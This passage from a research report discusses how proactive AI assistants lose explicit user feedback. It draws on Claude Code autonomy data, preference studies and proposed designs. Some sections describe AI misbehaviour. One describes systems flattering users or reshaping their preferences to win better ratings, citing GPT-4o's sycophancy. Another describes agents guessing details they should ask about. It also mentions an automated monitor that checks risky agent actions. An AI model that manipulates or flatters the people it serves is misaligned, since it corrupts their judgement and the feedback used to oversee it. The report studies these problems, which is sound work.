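| Record the user can edit | Feedback history, which users can delete | Memory, through "forget", beside a log of actions | Custom Rules, beside a view of current work | — |
| Where feedback goes | The user's briefing, and shared training in some cases | The user's agent, and shared training unless the user opts out | The user's dot; shared training — | The user's Duet; shared training — |

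Alexa at first asked customers whether to switch off a light, and later switched it off without asking if they had given permission once. These newer assistants both ask and act from the start, but they mostly ask only before actions that cost money or reach other people. How much they learn depends on what people do after an assistant asks or acts without asking.

### Automatic approval and interruptions in Claude Code

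The best public data on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands to complete tasks that users request. When Anthropic studied its use in late 2025 and early 2026, the tool asked for permission before each action by default, but users could approve everything automatically.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

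Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. A new user who approves each step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user lets Claude run and steps in when something goes wrong.

This means that interruptions can rise while the total number of objections falls. Users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If each turn produced five prompts, an invented figure, the objections in 100 turns would be:

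| | User approves each action | User lets Claude run |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | 500 | 0 |
| Refusals, at 7% | 35 | 0 |
| Interruptions | 5 | 9 |
| Total objections | 40 | 9 |

The real contrast is probably smaller, because both groups in Anthropic's data include people who approve by hand and people who don't. An interruption can also be more informative than a refusal. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% of them users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 5% they were changing the requirements partway through, and a prediction based on old data would miss such changes. But 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

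Interruptions might also rise because experienced users attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic points out, or because longer turns leave more time to interrupt. If new users' turns lasted one minute and experienced users' turns lasted three, interruption rates of 5% and 9% of turns would mean five interruptions per 100 minutes for new users and three for experienced ones. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more attentive from the beginning, since those who disliked the tool had probably left by then.

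Even so, the figures are evidence against the claim that people stop giving feedback entirely. Many users who stopped approving each action evidently kept watching. The tool also got explicit signals by asking for them. Claude paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and 35% of the times it stopped, it did so to offer a choice between approaches. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

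The figures aren't enough to calculate a correction rate, because nobody counted the mistakes in the turns that users left alone. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If every intervention corrected one mistake and mistakes fell from 10 to 5 per session, the share that staff corrected rose from 54% to 66%. If mistakes stayed at 10 per session, the share fell to 33%. The higher success rate makes the first scenario more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

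Programmers are also unusually well placed to notice errors. They requested the task, they can run the code, and they are often at the computer while Claude works, whereas nobody is watching when a dot researches internet providers while Anna sleeps. Anthropic warns that the pattern may not carry over to fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. In its data on other companies' agents, 87% of the simplest actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% of the most complex.

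### How much an approval reveals

People can say yes without paying much attention, so an assistant that waits for a yes may not avoid the problem of silence. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes a test of 1,053 paid developers, published by Anthropic. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it.

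In the worked model's terms, c was about 0.14 even though the tool asked a direct question that the person had to answer. If one command in 100 were dangerous and people approved all the safe ones, an approval would lower the chance of danger only from 1% to about 0.9%. Training a system on those approvals as if each were a considered judgement would be much the same mistake as designing a thermostat to count silence as approval.

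The developers were being paid to test a product and might have been more careful with their own files. Recognising a dangerous command also requires technical knowledge, but Anna needs none to see that she doesn't want curry. People probably read a $40 dinner order more closely than the tenth command in a row, so approvals for occasional purchases are better evidence than approvals for routine steps. No one has published refusal rates for Muse or Dots that would confirm this.

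Anthropic responded by asking users less often. On 14 August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most plans. In this mode, a second model checks risky actions instead of the user. This check would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test, so users are safer from that kind of error. But it only covers whether an action is dangerous or unauthorised, and its results can't show Anthropic which of two harmless designs the programmer would have preferred.

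The change also makes the February figures dated, because they describe people who began by approving each step and later chose to move away from that. Someone who started using Claude Code in September may never have gone through that stage, and may interrupt more or less than the earlier users did.

### Simulated users who answer

Researchers building proactive assistants often make up for scarce feedback by simulating users. In ProPerSim, a language model plays a person at home with a detailed persona. An assistant chooses when to make suggestions, the simulated person rates how well each one suits their preferences and situation, and the assistant learns from the ratings. Across 32 personas, the assistant's ratings improved steadily over time. The 1,000-persona study from February 2026 also trains proactive assistants through simulated interactions.

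ProPerSim shows that an assistant can learn when to speak up and what to offer if it gets regular ratings. An assistant that made ten suggestions a day would collect 140 ratings in two weeks from a simulated person who rated every one. It would collect about one if people rated suggestions as rarely as the programmers studied by Nam and colleagues did, and ten if they rated them as often as users of Meta's early research chatbot did.

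Real feedback can also arrive late. If Muse invites the wrong people to Anna's dinner, she may not find out until the dinner. By then the assistant could have made another 70 suggestions based on the same mistake about who her friends are.

Simulations include a written description of what each person wants, which companies lack. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by having the personas rate one suggestion in 100, or complain only about serious mistakes, and measuring how far the assistant's predictions drift from the description. The results would depend on how realistic the personas' silence was, so researchers would still need data from real users to decide when the personas should stay silent.

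### What the companies' logs could show

No one has yet published data on whether people who use Muse, Dots or Duet make fewer requests, correct a smaller share of mistakes or receive worse predictions as a result. The companies could answer much of this from their records.

The staggered launch of dots may give OpenAI a natural experiment. Pro subscribers in most markets could use dots from 29 September, but those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK couldn't until December. OpenAI could count how often both groups asked ChatGPT about bills, refunds or travel before and after the September launch. If requests fell from 20 to 12 a month where dots were available and from 20 to 19 where they weren't, the estimated effect of dots would be about seven fewer requests a month. The comparison should include every eligible subscriber, since those who chose to create a dot may have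 been busier or keener. Europeans may also have changed their habits for unrelated reasons.

Anthropic's waitlist could provide a cleaner test. If the company admitted people in random order, those still waiting would be a control group who also wanted Duet. Their requests to Claude would show what Duet's users would have asked for without it.

Measuring the correction rate is harder, because a log of actions doesn't show which ones were unwanted. But Muse keeps a record of everything it has done, so Meta could ask a random sample of users to go through a day's entries, mark the mistakes and say which ones they had already corrected. Repeating this over several months would show whether people become less attentive. The method would miss errors that users can't recognise from the record, such as Muse failing to find a cheaper flight.

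The claims about training depend on how each company labels unanswered suggestions when it prepares its data. OpenAI's help page indicates that ignored Pulse cards were not saved to the conversation history, so they did not enter shared training by that route. Only Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic can currently check whether an unanswered suggestion from Muse, Dots or Duet counts as a success, a failure or neither.

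## Is behaviour a better guide than stated preference?

Even if the companies' records showed that people ask for less, losing those requests would matter only if they had been good evidence of what people want. Netflix began to doubt ratings after it saw people give a documentary five stars and then watch a silly film. Economists tend to trust revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, over stated preferences, which people report. If the economists are right, an assistant that observes people closely could learn what they want without being told much.

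### Which emails people want help with

A recent experiment seems to support the economists. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who regularly handle email at work to imagine being a project manager at a large technology company. Each participant read descriptions of 15 pairs of emails and chose the one in each pair that they would rather have AI help them answer. The emails varied in whether they were urgent, whether they were hard to answer, whether the sender was important, and whether they were routine. Participants then ranked these four factors by importance.

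On average, people said urgency mattered most, followed by effort. But in their choices, how strongly they wanted help with an email correlated at about 0.6 with effort and about zero with urgency.

The researchers then tested three sets of weights to see how well each predicted the 750 choices:

| Basis for the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or unusual | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
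| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| What people said | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| What people chose | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

For example, a director asks for an updated slide within an hour in one email and a long quarterly report by next week in another. The weights based on what people said favour helping with the slide, while those based on what they chose favour helping with the report.

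Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should rely on behaviour, such as which suggestions people accept or override, instead of asking people in a settings page when they want help. Their experiment supports this only weakly. The last two rows differ by 27 choices out of 750, and the winning weights had an advantage because the researchers derived them from the same choices that they then predicted.

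The rankings were also closer than the weights suggest, with an average rank of 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort. If first place earned four points and last place one, urgency would get 29% of the points and effort 28%, instead of 40% and 30%. The ranking question was about what makes an email "worth drafting" and didn't mention AI. Someone could reasonably say that urgent emails deserve a reply first and still want help mainly with the long ones.

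Urgency made up 20% of the themes in the reasons participants gave right after each choice, and 23% of the themes in their answers at the end. The share of responses that mentioned urgency rose much more, from 20% to 66%, but this overstates any growing bias towards it because the final answers covered nearly three themes each, while the earlier ones covered about one.

The biggest problem is that the study counts answers to a direct question as behaviour. Participants didn't use an assistant. They were asked which of two emails they wanted help with, and their answers are explicit signals. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of explicit signal, a choice about a particular case and a general account of one's own preferences. It suggests that Anna's request for 17 degrees tonight is better evidence than her theory of what makes her feel cold. That is a good reason not to rely on settings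 pages, but it doesn't show that an assistant can do without requests.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) is an audit of Twitter (now X) that compared stated preferences with real behaviour. Twitter ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as whether a user would reply or linger. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten posts that this system would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten newest posts from accounts each person followed. The users then read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

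| | Newest first | Ranked by engagement |
|---|---|---|
| All posts: wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All posts: unwanted | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political posts: wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political posts: unwanted | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Engagement was a slightly helpful guide overall but a poor one for political posts. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the service with the engagement ranking, so a company that looked only at time spent would have missed this problem.

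Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third feed from the ten posts each person most wanted, out of the roughly 20 they had judged. They compared each feed with the newest-first one in standard deviations, a unit based on how much users' feeds normally vary. Engagement ranking increased the anger in posts by 0.47 standard deviations, while ranking by stated preference increased it by only 0.11. Hostility towards political opponents rose by 0.24 with engagement ranking and 0.05 with stated preference.

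But ranking by stated preference also gave people the most posts from their own political side and the fewest from the other. Posts attacking the reader's opponents made up 33% of political posts, almost the same as the 34% under engagement ranking. The feed was less hostile mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. People had answered honestly about what they wanted, and many didn't mind attacks on the other side.

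When a reader liked several posts equally, the researchers put the hostile ones last. This cut attacks on the reader's opponents to 17% of political posts. The change satisfied stated preferences just as well, because it only broke ties.

The third feed was simulated, and nobody used it. It could draw on only about 20 posts per person, around half of them selected for engagement, so it may understate how much civil disagreement people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They judged every post, whereas YouTube, for example, gets survey answers from only a few viewers.

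A later study, using a different method, also found a gap between what people say and what the feed promotes. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 American users in autumn 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own.

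The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive, so the mismatch doesn't affect everyone.

Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, but replies matched them poorly, probably because people often reply to argue. According to code that Twitter (now X) published in 2023, its ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues think this weighting may be why the feed promotes posts that conflict with people's values, though they analysed only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If they are right, part of the problem is X's choice of which behaviour to learn from.

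### Crisps and salad

Behaviour can mislead even someone who means well. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has emptied. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely assume that the guest wanted more. A preemptive assistant acts like a host who refills the bowl without asking.

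Their model divides a person into an impulsive self and a considered self. Suppose Anna watches short cookery videos. Each one is worth v = 2 units to her considered self while she is still interested, and takes time worth W = 1. After each video, there is a probability q that her considered self wants another. Once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her, but each time there is a probability p that her impulsive self carries on anyway. The average number of videos she watches, T, and her net benefit, S, are:

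T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the videos she wants, and the second covers those she watches on impulse.

| Version of the app | q | p | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| More interesting | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| More tempting | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 | 0 |

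Anna watches three videos instead of two whether the company makes the original app more interesting or more tempting, but the first change leaves her better off and the second leaves her worse off. The company can't tell which has happened from the increase in viewing. It can't tell from whether she comes back the next day either, because in the model she returns as long as her net benefit is above zero. If p rises past 2/3, she stops opening the app altogether, just after her viewing has reached its peak.

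One could tell the two cases apart by asking Anna the next morning whether she was glad she had watched. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a little extra data like this can help a company interpret the behaviour it records.

In the model, a person's considered preferences count as her real ones, but this is an assumption, not a finding. Someone who tells Netflix that she prefers documentaries may be describing the person she would like to be, and she might, on reflection, defend watching the silly film after a hard day. Viewing figures can't show whether she was glad to have spent the evening that way, so she would have to say.

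### When the assistant changes what people want

Anna's two selves disagree, but neither changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) considers people whose preferences do change, sometimes because of the assistant. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her two explicit instructions contradict each other.

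Suppose developers had trained the assistant to maximise Alice's later satisfaction. It might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than reminding her about her diet. Alice would end up eating badly and feeling sincerely content, though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help. Her contentment can't show whether the assistant did what she wanted, because the assistant helped create the preferences by which she now judges it.

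In a second, numerical example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theory videos, which he doesn't want. He rates the first video −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, three videos score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him. If every video is instead scored by Bob's final opinion, even the first earns +100.

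Carroll and colleagues argue that RLHF resembles this last case, because people judge an answer after reading it. The model can therefore gain by winning them over, as GPT-4o did with flattery in April 2025.

Sticking to a person's original preferences causes a different problem. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will try to keep him believing them, even if he later starts to have doubts. Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life, so an assistant that served his original ambition would make him miserable by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there.

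Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count, and find problems with all of them. The most cautious rule lets the assistant act only if acting would leave every version of the person at least as well off as doing nothing. This protects Bob from being converted, but in many situations it rules out any action. Forbidding all influence would also be a mistake, since people go to teachers and therapists partly to change.

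Hold-outs, periods when an assistant stays off so that people choose for themselves, can miss changes the assistant has caused in people's preferences. Suppose a thousand households like a bedroom at 19 degrees, and a random half of them get an assistant that sets it to 17. Two winters later, the assistant stays off for a few evenings. The households that have it now ask for 17.2 degrees on average, while those that never had it ask for 18.8. The hold-out evenings alone make the assistant look accurate to within 0.2 degrees. Comparing the two groups shows that it has lowered the preferred temperature by 1.6 degrees on average. This example is invented, so it doesn't show how often real assistants change people's preferences.

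Even that comparison doesn't show whether the shift was bad. People may sleep better in a cooler room, or they may have got used to a slightly worse one. Carroll and colleagues define influence the same way, as a difference from how preferences would have developed without the system, and treat whether it is desirable as a separate question.

### What to observe and what to ask

Behaviour is usually enough to learn a person's timing and habits. Anna may believe that she goes to bed at ten when her lights usually go off at twenty to eleven, and the record of the lights is more reliable than her memory. An assistant loses little if she never states her bedtime, provided that it learns from evenings when she turned the lights off herself, because once the assistant turns them off for her, the record shows the assistant's schedule.

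Reasons are much harder to observe, as the Nest owner's visiting daughter showed. Lai and colleagues' results suggest asking people about the particular change soon after it happens, instead of about what generally matters to them.

Past behaviour, almost by definition, doesn't predict exceptions. An assistant might find some in a calendar, but Anna has to mention others, such as her cold, or correct the assistant's mistake afterwards. Lost requests therefore do the most immediate damage when there is an exception.

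Long-term aims also need to come from the person, because behaviour may show only how often she falls short of them. A record of Alice's takeaways would help an assistant predict her next one, but it wouldn't show that she was trying to give them up. Her stated aim shouldn't bind her forever, so an assistant could ask her again every few months, preferably when she isn't hungry, since hunger might sway her answer.

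An assistant can learn little from a person's behaviour or requests about whether they would like something they have never been offered, so it has to suggest such things. If Anna keeps her bedroom at 15 degrees for a month and likes it, the trial may have revealed her taste or changed it, but she can at least say beforehand whether she wants to try it.

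## Designs that keep preferences observable

Six designs can recover some of the explicit signals lost when an assistant acts first. The assistant can suggest actions, ask questions, prepare drafts for approval, sometimes hold back, collect reasons with corrections, or let people write their preferences down. For example, if it suggests a cooler bedroom instead of setting one, Anna doesn't have to think of the idea herself, and the assistant still gets her answer. All six designs require some effort from the user, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

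### Suggest a change and let the person choose

ThermoCoach, an experimental system from the universities of Virginia and Michigan, suggested thermostat schedules but never controlled the heating or cooling. *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) describes a field trial in Virginia in the summer of 2014. For six weeks, sensors recorded when people were at home. ThermoCoach then emailed each household its current schedule alongside three alternatives, with estimated savings of 5%, 7% and 10% and a forecast of any loss of comfort. People could activate a schedule with one button or edit it first.

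Every home in the *ThermoCoach* trial (Pisharoty, 2014) had a Nest thermostat. One group programmed it by hand, another used Nest's automatic features, and a third programmed it by hand and received ThermoCoach's suggestions. The third group saved 4.7% more energy than the first and 12.4% more than the second. Compared with hand programming alone, ThermoCoach's schedules cost 5% less and Nest's automatic schedules cost 7% more.

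Eight of the 13 homes that received suggestions adopted a new schedule. Across all three groups, 15 homes had been keeping one temperature all day. All six that received suggestions changed this, and none of the other nine did. The suggestions therefore prompted choices that people probably wouldn't have made on their own.

Choosing among four schedules gives at most 2 bits of information, but editing one can give more. One household changed a daytime setting to protect its fish. Another kept rabbits at 79°F (26°C) and thought the suggested 87°F (31°C) was far too hot. But the researchers learned about the animals from interviews, and ThermoCoach could have recorded a changed number or a refusal but not the reason for it.

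Silence was still ambiguous. One participant vetoed a warmer bedroom because she was already having hot flushes, while another didn't remember getting the email. A log of activated schedules would not distinguish them.

Mather (2015) reports in *Researchers aim for smarter people, not smarter thermostats* that participants said they stayed comfortable, but the interviews also revealed problems in three homes. After two households accepted a suggestion, a fish tank overheated in one home and a wife came home to a hot house in the other. Both households revised their schedules. In the third home, an error stopped the new schedule from taking effect, and nobody noticed until the final interview, so the household had evidently chosen a schedule without checking it afterward.

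The trial involved one email in one summer, and the researchers distributed more than 27,000 flyers and door hangers to recruit their 36 households, most of which already wanted to save energy. They measured energy use, so the results can't show whether suggestions keep an assistant's predictions accurate over the years. The households' choices may also reflect the savings estimates. One man grew up believing that a constant temperature was the most efficient, and changed his schedule after he learned otherwise from ThermoCoach.

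### Ask before acting

An assistant can make a suggestion only if it has a reasonable guess. It can't work out from Anna's past bookings how many friends are coming to dinner on Friday. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents recognise such gaps. It gave seven agents 130 phone tasks with details missing, along with a log of 3,051 past events in an invented user's life. If the user wants to book "my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log shows which restaurant but not the time or the number of guests. The agents could question a simulated user, who answered only what they asked.

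Each task had an average of 0.89 details that only the user could supply, but the agents asked at most 0.35 questions per task. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. It obtained 44% of the details it needed to ask for. Some agents guessed a missing value, and others never treated it as a choice. One booked a round trip on the dates the app had already filled in.

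Ning and colleagues then told two agents to look for gaps and ask about them before starting. With Claude Sonnet 5, the success rate rose from 39% to 54%. Converted to 100 tasks, its results were:

| | Asks when it chooses | Told to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Details only the user could supply | 89 | 89 |
| Details obtained by asking | 23 | 76 |
| Unnecessary requests | 15 | 102 |

The agent obtained 53 more useful answers but made 87 more unnecessary requests, asking for details that were irrelevant, already in the log or already requested.

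The agents asked fewer questions when they had a longer record. As the researchers gave one model more of the log, it got better at inferring habits, but the share of necessary details it obtained from the user fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. As with Anna's heating, the extra data didn't help the model identify what the data lacked. The agents did ask 2.3 times as often when the user's preferred option was unavailable, so they responded more readily to an obvious obstacle than to their own uncertainty.

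Those questions served the task at hand, but an assistant that works while its user is asleep also needs answers it will use only later. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) invented 20 users with 284 standing preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events, that the users never volunteered. Eight agents helped these users with everyday tasks and could ask them questions. Later the user was offline, and the agent had to make decisions on its own, such as whether to accept an invitation to a crowded event.

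The agents chose correctly 15% to 24% of the time, compared with 83% to 97% when the researchers told them the relevant preference. Wu and colleagues deliberately picked preferences that a sensible default would violate, so agents should do better in ordinary use. More worryingly, pressing the agents to ask one question per session barely helped. Among the seven that complied, only 6% to 10% of the questions touched on any hidden preference.

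Designers can limit unnecessary questions by building a penalty for asking into the assistant. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026), an agent without this penalty asked 1.79 times as many questions and had a lower net benefit. The full agent also accounted for the risk of asking for sensitive information. Without this, its measured risk of obtaining such information rose from 0.058 to 0.092.

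People also can't always answer questions about what they want. In a walkthrough in *Beyond expert users* (2026), an agent helping a simulated shopper find a dress asked 20 questions before reviewing any options, and confirmed several times that the shopper didn't want pockets. The shopper could answer only some of the questions. The agent made faster progress once it described actual dresses, because the descriptions gave the shopper new features to care about. ThermoCoach's side-by-side schedules had the same advantage.

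All of these users were simulated and had unlimited patience. If real people stop answering after the third question, later answers will come disproportionately from those who don't mind being asked, as happens with satisfaction surveys.

### Draft first, then approve or edit

An assistant can avoid most questions by finishing the work and stopping before it takes effect. Suppose it drafts Anna's dinner invitation, which has five details: the guests, date, time, place and tone. If it gets each detail right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole draft is right 77% of the time.

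If Anna only approves or rejects the draft, her answer provides H(0.774) bits, where H(p) is the uncertainty about an event with probability p. If she corrects it carefully, she also shows which details were wrong and what they should have been:

Yes or no: H(0.774) ≈ 0.77 bits

Edit: 5 × H(0.95) + 0.25 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.83 bits

The edit is more than twice as valuable, and it takes Anna little extra effort because she wants the invitation to be right anyway. This is an advantage over ratings, which mainly help the provider.

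The signal disappears if she stops reading. Suppose she checks a share a of the drafts, fixes any mistakes she finds, and approves the rest unread. The chance that a draft she approved unchanged was right is:

0.774 / (0.774 + 0.226(1 − a))

Suppose an assistant drafts an invitation for Anna and is 77% confident that all five details are what she wants. If she checks every draft and approves only the correct ones, her approval raises that confidence to 100%. If she checks only 14% of drafts, about the share of paid developers who refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's test, and approves the rest unread, her approval raises it to only 80%. A designer could keep her attention by leaving the least certain detail, the time, blank so that Anna has to fill it in before the invitation can go out. She would still be approving the other four details, perhaps without looking.

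*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind and Cornell University, provides the best data available for this report on accepting AI-written text. For a week, 16 people used a text editor in which AI "partners" offered unprompted suggestions. After reading a suggestion, a writer could have the partner put it into the text, then accept or reverse the change. Writers requested 244 such changes and accepted 206 of them, or 84%.

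Acceptance probably means more here than it does with the tenth permission prompt in a row, because the writers had requested each change. They were much more likely to request one when the suggestion came after they selected a passage (54%) than after they paused in typing (12%). Selecting a passage had shown the partner where they might want help. An acceptance rate doesn't include what they changed afterwards.

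Even a user who edits carefully starts from the assistant's version. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat and Naaman, 2026) cites experiments in which AI help shifted the positions people took in their texts and what they believed later. If Anna leaves a sentence alone, she may agree with it, or the draft may have kept her from thinking of a different one. To find out what she would have written unaided, the assistant has to let her write some invitations from scratch.

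### Hold-outs and random variation

On randomly chosen occasions, a hold-out makes the assistant wait to be asked. It is the only one of the six designs that shows what people ask for when the assistant doesn't act first, but it needs many occasions to detect a gradual decline.

Suppose a provider wants to notice if the accuracy of its heating predictions drops from p₀ = 90% to p₁ = 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real drop. The standard formula for the number of hold-outs is:

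n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]² ≈ 253

If the 90% is itself an estimate from earlier hold-outs, the provider needs about 540 in each period.

If the assistant holds back on 5% of Anna's 100 heating changes a month, her household takes more than four years to supply 253 hold-outs. A thousand such households supply them in under two days, so hold-outs are far more useful for the shared model than for Anna's profile. But pooling the results can hide which households are affected. A drop in average accuracy from 90% to 85% could mean that predictions got slightly worse for every household, or that accuracy fell to 40% in one household in ten and stayed at 90% elsewhere.

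Hold-outs can still help the assistant detect a sudden, lasting change in a single household, such as Anna's new duvet. If she corrects 5% of mistakes, the assistant takes 20 occasions on average to detect the change. With 5% hold-outs as well, it takes about 10. If she corrects 30%, the same hold-outs only shorten the wait from 3.3 occasions to 3, so the assistant should save most of its hold-outs for people who rarely correct it.

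These calculations assume that Anna makes a request whenever the assistant holds back. After two years of automatic heating, she may lie there expecting the room to cool instead of asking. The assistant could tell her that it is leaving the heating to her tonight, but that may prompt her to choose a temperature on an evening when she otherwise wouldn't have bothered.

A provider could also vary the assistant's actions at random. Setting the bedroom half a degree higher on some nights would show whether Anna corrects it less often. Larger deliberate errors would let the provider measure the correction rate, c, directly, which hold-outs can't do. But if c is about 0.3, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 80 errors, and no user should be subjected to that many. Asking a sample of users to review what the assistant did the previous day is slower but does no harm.

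Withholding help also raises an ethical problem, because the person loses a service so that the provider can learn. The loss may be small. In the earlier example, acting on a 90% prediction saves Anna half a unit of effort, so with five hold-outs a month she loses 2.5 units out of 50. Some people may even be better off without the help. The ThermoCoach homes without Nest's automatic schedules spent less on energy than those with them. Providers often can't know whether their automation helps until they compare it with something else.

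This argument doesn't cover frost protection or a reminder to take medicine, where one missed action could do serious damage. For ordinary tasks, a provider should get consent, say roughly how often the assistant will hold back, and let people leave the experiment without losing the feature. Those who leave may differ from those who stay, which makes the results somewhat less accurate, but secret hold-outs would give people good reason to distrust the assistant.

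Yang and colleagues suggest a milder alternative, in which software calculates afterwards how other schedules would have performed. This could show a household how much energy it might have saved. These calculations can't replace hold-outs for learning preferences because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, people might have found those schedules uncomfortable and overridden them.

### Undo with a reason

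When Anna turns the heating up to 20, the dial doesn't record whether she means tonight or every night. The researchers who interviewed early Nest owners proposed "exception flagging", in which the thermostat would keep learning from ordinary adjustments and people would mark only the ones it should ignore. The man whose pregnant daughter came to stay could have marked the cooler setting as temporary.

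A display with two buttons, "just tonight" and "from now on", would do this with one extra tap. It would also speed up learning, because one press of "from now on" could replace the three corrections that a cautious assistant waits for. In the worked model, this cuts the average wait from 10 occasions to 3.3 if Anna corrects 30% of mistakes, and from 60 to 20 if she corrects 5%.

People don't always know which button to press. For example, someone who starts getting up early for a new job can't be sure the job will last. The researchers thought exceptions might be easier to recognise in retrospect, but they didn't know when or how a thermostat should prompt people to look back.

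The flag does little good if few people use it. Suppose 40 of 100 adjustments are exceptions and people flag 10 of those 40. The thermostat discards the 10 and learns from the other 90, which include 30 exceptions. The share of misleading data falls only from 40% to 33%.

The assistant could instead ask for a reason after it detects a pattern. Liz, a ThermoCoach participant, had accepted a schedule that let the house reach 83°F (28°C). Several times she saw that number on the thermostat and turned it down without thinking to check the schedule. She told the researchers she would have welcomed an email pointing out her repeated overrides and offering a cooler schedule. Yang and colleagues recommend this kind of follow-up. It should waste fewer questions than asking everyone, because the person has already shown that something is wrong.

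Reasons help a system that can use them. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, a small model fixed many more of the errors when given specific advice than when told only that something was wrong. The provider also has to act on what people say, and Mozilla's test of YouTube's controls suggests it may not. But the evidence for exception flagging itself comes from interviews, and an explanation button doesn't help with mistakes that people never notice.

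### Preferences people can write and edit

The writing study also tested a way to collect preferences before the assistant does anything. Participants created their own partners by describing a role for each, choosing which events could trigger it (a pause, the end of a sentence or a text selection), and writing the circumstances in which it should step in. One "Corporate Speak Partner" was to intervene when the language was too casual. Another was to suggest a character's thoughts when knowing them would help.

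Participants created 54 partners. Some pictured the finished piece and worked out what expertise it needed, while others started from the difficulties they usually had. One explained, "I knew myself well enough to know what potential blockers I would have." Setting up the assistant let participants state their preferences in advance, in far more detail than an editor could infer from their typing.

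Many of these preferences were short-lived. Participants used 35 of the 54 partners in only one writing session. They also ignored 58% of the 1,100 suggestions they received, although they had specified when they wanted help. Suggestions averaged about one a minute, and the software couldn't always distinguish a writer who was stuck from one who was thinking.

Ignored suggestions were unusually easy to interpret in this editor. Each suggestion first appeared as a small tag that faded after 15 seconds, and writers had to click the tag to read it. An ignored tag is therefore not evidence about the suggestion's quality, because the writer hadn't read it, but it may reflect the timing or the choice of partner. A provider that records opening and accepting separately can avoid mistaking bad timing for a bad suggestion.

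The record still had gaps. One participant complained that a partner had stayed quiet when it should have joined in, and a log of responses to suggestions would not show that. Zhang and colleagues propose that the software point out partners that the writer keeps ignoring or that rarely appear, and suggest changes to those partners' instructions, which the writer could accept or reject.

Participants rated the help 8.1 out of 10, but the study can't show whether people would bother with this setup on their own. The participants worked for a large software company and already used AI for writing. The researchers paid them $140 each, had them create two partners during training, and asked for at least four writing sessions.

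Consumer products offer simpler versions. Some chatbots let people inspect and edit what the assistant remembers about them, and in 2025 and 2026, Threads, Instagram and YouTube introduced ways for users to say what they want in their feeds. A line such as "more woodworking, less politics" can convey what might otherwise take dozens of skipped videos to infer. It can also express interest in a subject the feed has never offered, which viewing history would not reveal.

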